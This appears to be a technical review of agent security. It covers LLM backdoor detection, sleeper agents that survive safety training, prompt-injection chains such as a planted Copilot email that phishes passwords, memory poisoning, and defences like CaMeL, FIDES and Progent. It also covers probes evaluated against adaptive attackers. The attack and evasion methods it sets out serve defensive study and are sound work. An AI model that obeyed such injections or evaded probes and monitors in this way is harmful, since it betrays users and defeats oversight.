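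The scanner mainly finds fixed phrases. An attacker who knows this could use a trigger that depends on context and train the model not to react to anything similar. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also lists changing triggers and triggers based on general features of a text as difficult to detect.

Another method finds text that resembles the trigger. In one test in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a model repeated a hostile phrase whenever a prompt began with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them activated the backdoor. Such a result gives an investigator a lead, but anyone who only checked whether the suggested phrases caused harm would conclude that the model was safe.

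Boisvert and colleagues tested Watch the Weights, which compares a fine-tuned model with its base model and looks for unusual activity along the directions in which the weights changed most. It detected every attack, but it also flagged 97 per cent of harmless customer-service tasks and all harmless web tasks. The researchers had calibrated it on data that did not closely match the agent's real tasks. Owners should therefore measure false alarms on their agent's own tasks before relying on such a detector.

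### Auditing fine-tuning jobs

Companies that offer language models as a service often let customers fine-tune them, and a customer may use poisoned data to remove a model's safeguards. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used a language model agent to audit fine-tuning jobs. The agent could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, run tests and write code. It then gave each job a risk score from 0 to 10.

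The researchers tested it on eight attacks and five harmless jobs, with 20 audits of each. The attacks included backdoors, training data written in a secret code, and small amounts of harmful data hidden in a harmless dataset. With every tool available, the agent detected 56.2 per cent of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. In some audits, it learned the secret code from the training examples and used it to obtain harmful answers from the model.

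The false-alarm rate is very uncertain because the researchers ran only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a rate of 1 per cent means one false alarm. When they allowed no false alarms, the share of attacks caught by the agent with every tool fell from 56.2 to 6.2 per cent. An agent with fewer tools caught 47.7 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and 45.3 per cent with no false alarms, so it may be the safer choice.

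Even if the false-alarm rate were really 1 per cent, most alarms could be false. If 100 out of 100,000 jobs were malicious, the agent would detect about 56 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless jobs. Only about 5 per cent of its alarms would be real, so a provider would need people or further tests to review them.

Egler and colleagues tried but failed to distract the agent with misleading training data. They expect that more skilled attackers could succeed, for example with better hidden codes, triggers based on meaning, or training data that manipulates the auditor. The audit also requires access to the training data, so it cannot help someone who has downloaded a finished model from an unknown source.

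### Whether more training removes a backdoor

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave language models backdoors and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise the backdoors' triggers more accurately.

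Adversarial training can leave a backdoor in place because it penalises bad behaviour only on the inputs that developers find. If they do not know the trigger, they may find only inputs that resemble it. The model can then learn to misbehave only when the exact trigger appears, so it passes later tests.

Other kinds of further training have had mixed results. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors. Boisvert and colleagues gave a poisoned customer-service agent three rounds of reinforcement learning on clean tasks. Its success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 35 to 45 per cent, but the backdoor still worked 99.6 per cent of the time. The trigger never appeared in this training, so the agent was never penalised for responding to it.

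More specialised methods have done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which alters a model's internal values during training, removed backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger. It also reports that probes detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, with near-perfect accuracy in controlled tests. These results show that backdoors are not always permanent, but researchers obtained them on models they had poisoned themselves. An owner who does not know the trigger cannot confirm that such a method worked on a suspect model.

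### Keeping the means to retrain

Deleting poisoned data from a dataset does not change a model that has already learned from it. The most reliable remedy is to return to a version of the model saved before it was trained on the poisoned data, and retrain from there without that data. Developers therefore need to keep the frozen data, the training code, earlier versions of the model and the provenance records.

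Retraining removes backdoors that came from the deleted data, but it cannot remove poison that nobody has found. Retraining is affordable for an agent fine-tuned on a few thousand records but very expensive for a large base model. With the voting method, a developer who deletes one record has to retrain only the model that learned from it. An owner who built an agent on someone else's poisoned base model usually cannot retrain that model and has to fine-tune a different one instead.

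## Securing what an agent reads and remembers while it runs

An agent trained on clean data still reads emails, web pages and stored notes that an attacker may have written. Hardened models follow instructions in such text less often than older models, but still sometimes do, and attackers can also fool model-based filters. The designs below assume that an injection will sometimes work on the model and use ordinary software to limit the consequences.

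### From a planted email to a stolen password

The EchoLeak flaw, which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, needed no action by the user. In their talk *From Prompts to Pwns*, Lynch and Harang (2025) of NVIDIA's security staff traced a similar attack on Copilot in which the user plays a part.

An attacker sends an employee an email containing an instruction for Copilot to request the user's login details and then display a link if the user asks about payroll. Copilot searches the user's mail and documents to answer questions, so the email can take effect even if the employee never opens it. When the employee later asks where to find payroll information, the search returns the planted email and Copilot asks the employee to log in again. The employee types an email address and password, and Copilot displays a link that appears to lead to the company's payroll site. The link actually leads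 to the attacker's site and its address contains the login details, so opening it sends them to the attacker.

The table shows where a defender could interrupt this flow. The measures for the first, second, fourth and fifth stages follow Lynch and Harang's recommendations.

| Stage | Possible cut | What it costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| The email enters the searchable mailbox | Leave mail from outsiders out of the search | Copilot can no longer answer questions about that mail |
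| The search puts it next to trusted documents | Process outside mail separately from sensitive data | Some questions need both |
| The model obeys the instruction | Use a hardened model or a filter | Some attacks still work |
| The reply contains the attacker's link | Remove links the model writes and show only links from a fixed list | Users lose some useful links |
| The browser contacts the attacker's site | Restrict which sites the page may load images and code from | Does not stop a user who clicks |

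The last two cuts don't depend on recognising the attack. They matter most for flaws that can be exploited without the user clicking anything, because a browser may request an image as soon as it displays a reply, and the image's address can carry private data. Neither cut would stop Copilot from giving the employee false information.

### Add-ons and repositories

An agent's add-ons can also expose it to attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) cites ShadowPrompt, a flaw in Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome that became public in March 2026. A malicious web page could inject instructions and send out the user's data if the user merely visited it. Nobody had tampered with the extension, so checking its signature would not have revealed the flaw.

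Attackers can also tamper with the material a coding agent works on. Kim and colleagues cite an incident in which attackers used prompt injection to reach private repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Lynch and Harang demonstrated an attack that needs no prompt injection. The attacker publishes a software package that runs a hidden program during installation, then proposes a change that adds the package to a project's list of requirements. When a user asks an agent to help test the change, the agent installs the package and the hidden program runs on the user's machine.

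In another demonstration, Lynch and Harang hid instructions in a file of coding rules that the editor Cursor passes to its agent. The instructions used characters that don't appear on screen, so a person reviewing the file would see only a harmless rule. They recommend running an agent's commands in an isolated environment, away from sensitive data and from tools that can reach the network. This limits the damage whether the agent was deceived or simply installed what the project required.

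### Poisoning retrieval and memory

Many agents search their documents and memories by meaning. A program converts each stored text *m* and each request *q* into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares them with a score such as

similarity(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*m*‖)

which is highest when the two lists point in the same direction. The agent receives the few texts with the highest scores. A poisoned text therefore has to get into the store, outrank other texts for the victim's request, and then influence what the agent does.

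AgentPoison targets the ranking of stored entries. The attacker plants a few entries and searches for a trigger phrase that moves any request containing it close to those entries. Requests without the trigger retrieve ordinary entries, so the agent appears to work normally. The attacker must be able to write to the store and get the trigger into a request.

To carry out the MINJA attack, an attacker only needs to be able to send requests to an agent that saves its past work as examples. The attacker's requests lead the agent to write a misleading record of how it solved a task. When another user makes a similar request, the agent retrieves the record and copies the harmful step in it. This route depends on users sharing one memory, so giving each user a separate store blocks it. Separate stores don't prevent an email from leading an agent to save a false note in its own user's memory.

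### A detector that loses its evidence

A defender might try to catch poisoned memories by watching how the agent uses them. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, studied a detector that checks the log of tool calls for a memory lookup followed by an outgoing message. If the attacker's address is available only in memory, the agent has to look it up before sending anything there.

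In a MINJA-style attack on GPT-4.1, this pattern appeared in all 80 successful attacks when the agent used a tool to search its memory. It appeared in none of the 141 successful attacks when the surrounding software inserted the memories into the context, because the agent made no lookup for the log to record. Any detector that relies on the same log would also miss memory retrieval done this way. The 141 successes came from only nine configurations, and the experiment does not estimate how often real attackers would escape detection.

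Harmless messages often produce the pattern too, for example when an agent looks up a colleague's address before writing to them. Across 13 models, the false-alarm rate ranged from 24.7 to 57.6 per cent. If 1 per cent of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85 per cent of alarms would be real. Leong also tried flagging messages to outside addresses, but this caught all 129 legitimate business emails in the test. In an earlier version of the paper, Leong recommended the detector as a first filter, but later withdrew that advice.

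Developers can restore the missing evidence by logging every retrieval, including those made by the surrounding software. This would not reduce the false alarms, because the log still would not show whether a memory came from the user or an attacker. Storing each memory's source with it would be more useful. If an agent summarises an outsider's email in a note, the note should remain untrusted in every later session.

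### One email task in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, tracks the source of every value the agent handles. It builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which a privileged language model plans the work and never receives untrusted text, while a quarantined one processes that text but has no tools.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains CaMeL with the example of a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. An attacker could have written that email and included an instruction to give the attacker's address as Bob's.

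1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the latest email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address, and sends a reminder to the result. The model writes the subject and body at this point, before anything has fetched the email.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and stores it in a variable. It attaches tags recording where the text came from and who may read it.
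3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. Its answer must have the form of an email address, but the injection can make it return the attacker's.
4. The interpreter stores the address with a tag showing that it came from the email. The privileged model doesn't see it.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the rule for the email tool, which requires a trusted recipient. The address came from untrusted text, so the interpreter asks the user to approve it, unless it is already on a list of trusted addresses.

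Willison's original design would have stopped after the third step and sent the reminder to the attacker, because separating the two models protects the choice of tools but not the values passed to them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which expresses agents in a formal programming language, works through a similar task in which the injection cannot alter the subject or body of the message, and the recipient's address stays marked as untrusted.

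The fifth step also reveals a weakness, because if Bob isn't a known contact, the user has to approve the message even when the email contains no attack. A user who sees many such requests may start approving them without reading the address.

### What CaMeL's guarantee covers

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that an injection in CaMeL can change the value of a variable but cannot add a tool call to the program. The tags let the interpreter block a harmful value before a tool uses it. Because the interpreter applies fixed rules, this protection works however persuasive the injection is, provided that the rules and tags are correct and the request is trustworthy. If a user pastes an attacker's text into the request, the privileged model treats it as the user's own.

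*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) lists two further gaps, both of which CaMeL's developers acknowledge. First, CaMeL does not try to prevent harm done by text alone, such as a false summary that leads the user to a bad decision. Second, information can leak through a side channel, meaning an observable effect of the program other than the data it sends. For example, if a program opens a certain web page only when a private message mentions a merger, the site's owner learns whether the message mentions one, even though the request contains none of its text.

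Some tasks also can't be planned in advance. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the privileged model can't choose tools without reading the list, but reading it would expose the plan to injections.

How much CaMeL hampers an agent depends heavily on the underlying model. Narisetty and colleagues report its developers' results with OpenAI's o3, which completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks under attack with CaMeL and 84 per cent without. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's slowness to writing the program, rewriting it after errors, and making extra calls to the quarantined model. Small models may fail to write a usable program. In one example in *CapLite* (2026), CaMeL called a model with 1.7 billion parameters 30 times without running any tools.

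CaMeL also checks each tool call only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues added software that checks every path the program could take before it starts. For instance, the software can reject a program that disconnects a computer from the network without first getting approval, and return the faulty path so the model can repair the program. It treats loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe programs.

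### Labels on information in FIDES

FIDES, a design from Microsoft, lets the planning model work step by step and read trusted results along the way (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). It attaches two labels to every piece of data. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it.

When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. Anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, the readers of a text based on both are

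{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

Software outside the model then applies two rules. It allows a tool call with serious consequences only if trusted data led to the call, and it allows a call that sends information only if every recipient is allowed to read that information. The second rule limits the damage when an attack gets past the first, since an agent under an attacker's influence still can't send a private document to a stranger.

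Without refinement, the first rule would block much ordinary work. If a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, everything the planning model does after reading the emails counts as untrusted, including the choice to send a message. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results from the planning model by storing them in variables. A quarantined model writes the summary into another variable, and the planning model passes that variable's name to the messaging tool. The choice of tool and recipient remains trusted, and a more precise rule allows the message itself to contain untrusted text, though the colleague may still receive a false summary.

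Sometimes the planning model needs to learn something from untrusted data. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer, which carries one bit of information, or to a choice among *n* options, which carries at most log₂ *n* bits. An owner may decide that such a limited answer is safe to use, but its safety depends on the question. If the question is whether to make a payment, one bit is enough to approve a fraudulent one.

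Costa and colleagues proved that the labels can prevent secret data from flowing directly to places where an attacker could observe it. The proof excludes information revealed by the agent's choice and order of tool calls, so it does not cover the leak in the merger example. Preventing those leaks too would mean forbidding nearly every outside action after the agent had read anything secret.

With its rules switched on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, though these attacks were static. Under the same rules, it completed 8 per cent more tasks on average than a simpler planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more with o1. Labelling mistakes are also a risk. Narisetty and colleagues note that the released version treats unlabelled data as trusted.

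### Rules on tool calls in Progent

Progent limits which tools an agent may call and with what arguments, without tracking where the arguments came from. Developers can place it between an existing agent and its tools, whereas CaMeL requires them to rebuild the agent.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. A language model reads the request and writes rules that allow the agent only to search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes new rules that allow the agent to read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent has found the account name, the model limits posting to that account. If one of the recent messages instructs the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger, the rules still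 don't allow the agent to send email.

A separate program compares each new set of rules with the old one. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that rules *P* allow, an update to *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

meaning that the new rules allow nothing the old ones blocked. Any other update needs approval from a person or from a rule set in advance. In AgentDojo, 6 per cent of updates needed approval. An attacker who deceives the rule-writing model therefore cannot widen the agent's permissions unless the approver agrees.

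The protection is weaker when a task leaves a detail open. In the reminder to Bob, the first rules might allow an email to any address, because the address isn't known yet. After reading the planted email, the model could narrow the rule to the attacker's address. The update would take effect automatically, since it only removes permissions. CaMeL would still mark the address as untrusted.

Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that use only permitted calls, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product. They also exclude attacks on the text of the agent's answer. *CapLite* includes a case in which an agent protected by Progent requested a web address that the attacker had supplied. Such a request can also leak private data.

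On AgentDojo, Progent lowered the success rate of static attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. The approver in that test accepted every request to widen the rules, to imitate a careless user. The result therefore provides little evidence about the approval step and mostly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote rules while reading known attacks. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may lead the update mechanism to relax the rules, a risk that automatic approval does not remove.

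### Ten defences against an adapting attacker

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker that revised its injections. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote an injection, received the number of user tasks on which it had succeeded, and tried again for six rounds. The same text had to work across several user requests, and the attacker had no information about which defence was in use. The test covered 389 pairs of a user task and an attack goal from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks.

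The table gives results for agents running on GPT-4o mini. DataFilter is a language model that removes injections from text, and DRIFT compares the agent's actions with a plan. ROPE, which some of the same researchers built, blocks sensitive arguments that come from untrusted content. The last column gives utility without an attack.

| Defence | Static attack | Adaptive attack | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
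| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

The other three defences, two based on prompting and one a filter, let through between 40 and 49 per cent of adaptive attacks. The full results show that CaMeL, ROPE and Progent all held up, although Progent is described in a caption in the paper as the only one of five apparently strong defences that the attacker failed to weaken. The share of attacks that Progent let through was low but never close to zero on this model.

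The successful attack on PIGuard shows why limits on actions worked better than filters. A user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker wrote the injection as an ordinary invoice with a new account number. PIGuard is designed to detect text that reads like an instruction, and it found none. Attacks on agents protected by PIGuard succeeded in 17 per cent of cases when the user's request specified every detail, and in 54 per cent when the request let the document determine the action. The 54 per cent figure is approximate because only 24 of the 389 cases were of that kind.

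CaMeL's zero needs some qualification, because the agent completed only about a quarter of its ordinary tasks with CaMeL on GPT-4o mini, and an agent that often fails to act gives an attacker fewer chances. On GPT-5.4 mini, it completed 52.6 per cent of tasks with CaMeL, compared with 77.2 per cent without a defence, and both kinds of attack succeeded 1.8 per cent of the time. Progent did slightly worse under adaptive attack on some other models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, where its attack success rate rose from 1.5 to 3.6 per cent.

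These rates probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve. The attacker had only six rounds and no knowledge of the defence. For Progent and DRIFT, the search also ran against versions with a cheaper supporting model than in the final test. Extending the search against PIGuard to 12 rounds raised the attack's success rate from 28.0 to 30.8 per cent. The attacker also had to submit new text even when an old injection worked better, so its success rate could fall below that of the static attack. FIDES was not among the ten defences tested.

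Ma and colleagues repeated most of the tests on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. With Progent, GPT-4o mini completed 6.7 per cent of ordinary tasks, down from 46.7 per cent, and adaptive attacks still succeeded 12.7 per cent of the time. With ROPE, it completed 43.3 per cent of ordinary tasks, and 2.9 per cent of attacks succeeded. The team did not run CaMeL because it would have needed new rules for every set of tasks. Rules that suit a benchmark may not suit a real job.

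### Why one failed attack proves little

Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe tested Progent with an attack written for it. The injection presented the harmful action as a routine step that the user had already authorised, to try to get the rule-writing model to permit it. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both as the agent and to write the rules. They ran the test three times on eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo sets.

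| Task set | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one, which could mean that Progent is robust or that the attack was poor. The injection had to get one model to permit an action and another to carry it out. Narisetty and colleagues point out that wording mild enough to get permission from the first model may have been too weak to make the second one act. They did not test the new attack on an undefended agent, so its strength is unknown.

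They also wrote the attack by hand and, unlike a real attacker, did not revise it after seeing it fail. The workspace tasks add no evidence, because the standard attack never succeeded there even without a defence. Leaving them out raises the average attack success rates with Progent to about 6.4 per cent for the standard attack and 4.0 per cent for the adaptive one. Repeating the same attack three times shows that the measurement is stable but does not test any new attack.

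A harder test would limit the attacker to calls the rules already allow, such as a payment to a different account. Narisetty and colleagues name this as the next experiment.

Progent's drawbacks were clearer than its benefits. Under the standard attack, the agent completed 47.5 per cent of Slack tasks without Progent and 20.8 per cent with it. The protected agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, because a model had to write the rules and consider updating them after each tool call. A stronger model might write better rules and lose less utility, as in the AutoDojo results on AgentDojo, but the agent would still need the extra calls.

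### Checking outputs in ordinary code

Software can also inspect a model's output before anyone receives it. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for Swept AI, a company that sells security tests, put three secrets in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro and had another copy of the model try to extract them. The attacker sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds and used the replies to improve its attempts. The attacker was the user, so the test did not involve instructions planted by a third party.

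Defences that relied on the model or screened incoming messages all failed. Filtering the attacker's messages failed after 39 rounds, and repeating the security rules at both ends of the prompt lasted longest, at 277 rounds. Only a simple program that blocked any reply containing part of the system prompt held. Deep and colleagues report no leaks with it in 15,000 attacks, although they describe six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000.

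The result is less impressive than it looks, because the scoring program and the filter checked for the same things. The scorer counted a leak only if the reply contained a secret, the assistant's name or a run of words from the prompt. The filter blocked replies containing such text, so almost no leak that the scorer could recognise would get through. If the model had spelled out a secret letter by letter or put it into a simple code, the filter would have passed the reply and the scorer would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs miss encoded and reworded secrets.

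The task also suited this kind of check unusually well, because the developer knew the three secrets in advance and no legitimate reply needed to contain them. But an email assistant handles private information that nobody has listed, and often has to send some of it to the right person. A search for fixed strings can't determine whether a profit forecast belongs in a particular message.

Deep and colleagues recommend keeping passwords and access keys out of the prompt. A separate service can hold them and carry out operations when the model requests them. The model then has no passwords or keys to reveal, although an attacker may still cause it to request the wrong operation.

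## Using explanations to detect and diagnose attacks

Limiting an agent's tools contains the damage from an attack but reveals little about what happened inside the model. Explanations can help show this, and defenders use them for both detection and diagnosis. A detector checks explanations while the agent runs and raises an alarm when one looks abnormal. It has to work on every input, before the agent acts, and against attackers who know about it. After a failure, an investigator uses explanations to find the cause, and can spend days on one case and rerun the agent with a suspected cause removed.

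### Attributing an action to its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to an output. SHAP, a popular family of attribution methods, estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory.

Suppose a drone sets its turn rate from a distance sensor and the direction of its goal. An investigator replaces one or both readings with typical values to find out what each contributes.

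| Distance | Goal direction | Turn rate |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 0 |
| Actual | Typical | 4 |
| Typical | Actual | 2 |
| Actual | Actual | 10 |

The turn rate rises by 4 when the actual distance is restored first and by 10 − 2 = 8 when it is restored second. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, so distance gets (4 + 8)/2 = 6 and goal direction gets (2 + 6)/2 = 4. The two values add up to 10, the whole change in turn rate.

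With *n* readings, the value for reading *i* is

φᵢ = Σ over *S* of [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

where *S* runs over every set of the other readings, and *f*(*S*) is the output when only the readings in *S* have their actual values. Twenty readings have more than a million combinations, so programs estimate the values from a sample.

LIME, another attribution method, runs the model on many altered copies of an input and fits a simple linear formula to the outputs, and the formula's weights are the explanation. Attackers can use attributions too. *TooBadRL* (2025) uses a similar fit to estimate Shapley values for control policies, as part of a method for designing backdoor triggers.

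A saliency map scores each pixel by the size of the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. This is quick to calculate but measures sensitivity, not contribution. If the drone's turn rate follows the formula 4*a* + 2*b* + 4*ab*, where *a* and *b* go from 0 (typical) to 1 (actual), the scores at the actual readings are 8 for *a* and 6 for *b*. They add up to 14, although the turn rate is only 10, because each score includes the whole joint effect.

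An attack may disturb the usual pattern of scores. If a patch of empty sky contributes most to the decision to turn sharply, the image is suspect even if the turn looks normal.

### Attention patterns and probes

Language models contain many attention heads, components that determine how much each earlier token influences the current one. Each head's weights add up to 1. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, look at these weights just before the model starts its answer and calculate, for each head,

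ρ = *I* / (*I* + *D*)

where *I* is the total weight on the developer's instructions and *D* is the weight on the untrusted data. A head that puts 0.3 on the instructions and 0.1 on an email has a ratio of 0.75. If an injection in the email changes the weights to 0.1 and 0.3, the ratio falls to 0.25.

A probe takes a list of such ratios, or of other internal values *h*, and calculates a score

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

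where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The probe adds little computation because the model has already produced *h*. But a high score only shows that the internal values contain some information. The model may not be using it.

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this difference on Qwen3-4B, a small 36-layer model acting as a customer-service assistant. When the model obeyed an injection, they reran it and replaced its internal values at one layer with the average from runs in which it had resisted. A probe could detect attacks at the first layer, but replacing values in the first 18 layers rarely changed what the model did. At layer 24, the replacement made the model resist in about nine cases out of ten. Random changes of the same size had a much smaller effect.

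### Building a detector

1. **Choose a signal close to the event that matters.** To stop an agent from obeying injections, a signal that predicts obedience is more useful than one that recognises suspicious wording. Attention and probe signals require white-box access.
2. **Fit the detector on harmless and hostile inputs** that have similar lengths, formats and subjects, and test it on data from another source. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, cite a study in which probes had learned to recognise which dataset an example came from, and another in which length or position could explain a near-perfect score.
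3. **Include hard harmless cases,** such as a security newsletter that quotes an injection or an installation guide full of commands.
4. **Set the false-alarm rate** using harmless inputs that played no part in the fitting. For a rate of 5 per cent, choose the score that 5 per cent of them exceed, and then measure how many attacks exceed it.
5. **Let an attacker optimise against the finished detector.** Count only attacks that still reach their goal, because one that avoids detection by becoming harmless is a success for the defender.

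Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can't replace the fourth step.

### A probe before and after an adaptive attack

Wen and colleagues trained a probe on layer 24 and compared it with Protect AI's detector, a filter that reads only the text. The harmless test cases were 100 questions written to contain words typical of injections. The last two columns give the share of attacks detected at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

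| Detector | AUROC | Ordinary attacks | Attacks optimised against the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 24 probe | 0.993 | 100% | 47.5% |
| Protect AI | 0.709 | 62.5% | 60.0% |

The layer 24 probe was robust to changes in surface wording. When attackers replaced letters with similar-looking digits, it detected every attack, while a probe on the first layer detected only 13 per cent. But a white-box attacker who optimised against the layer 24 probe reduced its detection rate to about 48 per cent, and the model still followed the injections.

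The text filter detected those attacks better than the probe did. But nobody optimised against the filter in this test, and adaptive attackers had already beaten it in other work, so the result doesn't establish that it is the stronger detector. The result does show that an attack tuned to evade one signal may still be detectable with another. Wen and colleagues describe their probe as a complementary signal and not a defence to use alone.

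The method was also much weaker on agents. In tests with InjecAgent and AgentDojo, a probe perfectly detected whether a tool result contained an injection. A probe for whether the agent would obey the injection reached an AUROC of only 0.72 on InjecAgent and 0.54, close to chance, on AgentDojo. Replacing internal values at a single token had no more effect than random changes. An agent generates many tokens between reading an injection and acting on it, so there may be no single point at which a detector can detect the decision. The samples were small, with 62 cases from InjecAgent and 24 from AgentDojo.

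### Why most alarms are false

A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent sounds low, but attacks are usually rare. Suppose that one input in 1,000 contains an attack and a detector catches every one. Out of 100,000 inputs, it correctly flags 100 attacks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 99,900, or 4,995. The share of alarms that are real is

100 / (100 + 4,995) ≈ 2 per cent

If an adaptive attacker reduces detection to 48 per cent, the share falls to about 1 per cent.

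Even if a detector caught every attack, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1 per cent for half of its alarms to be real. Showing that the rate is this low takes about 3,000 harmless inputs without a false alarm. A set of 100 hard cases is far too small, because a detector that raised no false alarms on them could still have a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent.

False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because they read many texts in one task. If an agent reads 20 harmless tool results, and the detector has an independent 5 per cent chance of flagging each one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Stopping the agent at every alarm would interrupt most ordinary tasks. A detector with this error rate is better suited to triggering a second check that takes little compute.

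### Recognising an attack and predicting obedience

Blocking a correctly detected injection can prevent useful work, because a model often ignores the injection and completes the user's task. Qin and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 500 attacked texts and asked it to classify each as positive or negative. With the weakest instructions they tested, 322 of the attacks failed without any defence. A detector that blocked every injection would have stopped the model from completing those 322 tasks.

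BASIS therefore uses two probes, one for whether an injection is present and one for whether the model will obey it, and blocks the input only if both scores are high. It blocked 12.4 per cent of the 322 harmless failures, and 1.6 per cent of all attacks got through and succeeded.

The experiments support separating the two predictions. Averaged over six models and four tasks, the first probe distinguished attacked inputs from clean ones perfectly. Its score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the second probe. On Qwen3-8B, the first probe relied on about 10 attention heads per task and the second on 100 to 300.

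Qin and colleagues then tested adaptive attackers on one model and one task. Attackers who optimised against the second probe lowered its detection of successful attacks from 94.0 to 73.3 per cent. The share of all attacks that got through and succeeded rose from 0.6 to 24.0 per cent, partly because the adaptive attacks were stronger. On the undefended model, 90 per cent of them worked, compared with 10 per cent of ordinary attacks. BASIS blocked every successful attack in the other three adaptive tests. Each test used only 50 attacks, so the 24 per cent is 12 successes, with a 95 per cent interval of about 14 to 37 per cent.

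The approach may also be riskier for an agent than for a model that gives one answer. If BASIS lets an injection through because the model will probably ignore it, the text stays in the agent's history and could still influence a later step.

Gupta and Tembey compared five internal signals on two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B. They used 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless texts in the same format. The table gives AUROC first for attacks that worked, then for attacks that failed.

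| Signal | What it measures | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Whether a prompt contains an injection | 0.637 / 0.898 | 0.821 / 0.980 |
| J-Lens | Attack-related concepts in the model's internal values | 0.753 / 0.850 | 0.519 / 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving away from the user's instruction | 0.949 / 0.691 | 0.887 / 0.636 |
| Role probe | How far untrusted text resembles a system message inside the model | 0.822 / 0.631 | 0.802 / 0.757 |
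| Exposure probe | Whether the agent has just read an injection | 0.873 / 0.812 | 0.855 / 0.615 |

PIShield and J-Lens were better at detecting attacks that failed, likely because an obvious injection produces a strong signal but is also easy for the model to reject. The other three were better at detecting attacks that worked, perhaps because they come closer to measuring how the untrusted text affects the answer.

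An overall score can therefore lead a defender to choose the wrong detector. On Gemma, PIShield had the best AUROC for all attacks combined, 0.935 compared with 0.707 for Attention Tracker. But most of those attacks had failed, and Attention Tracker did better on the ones that worked.

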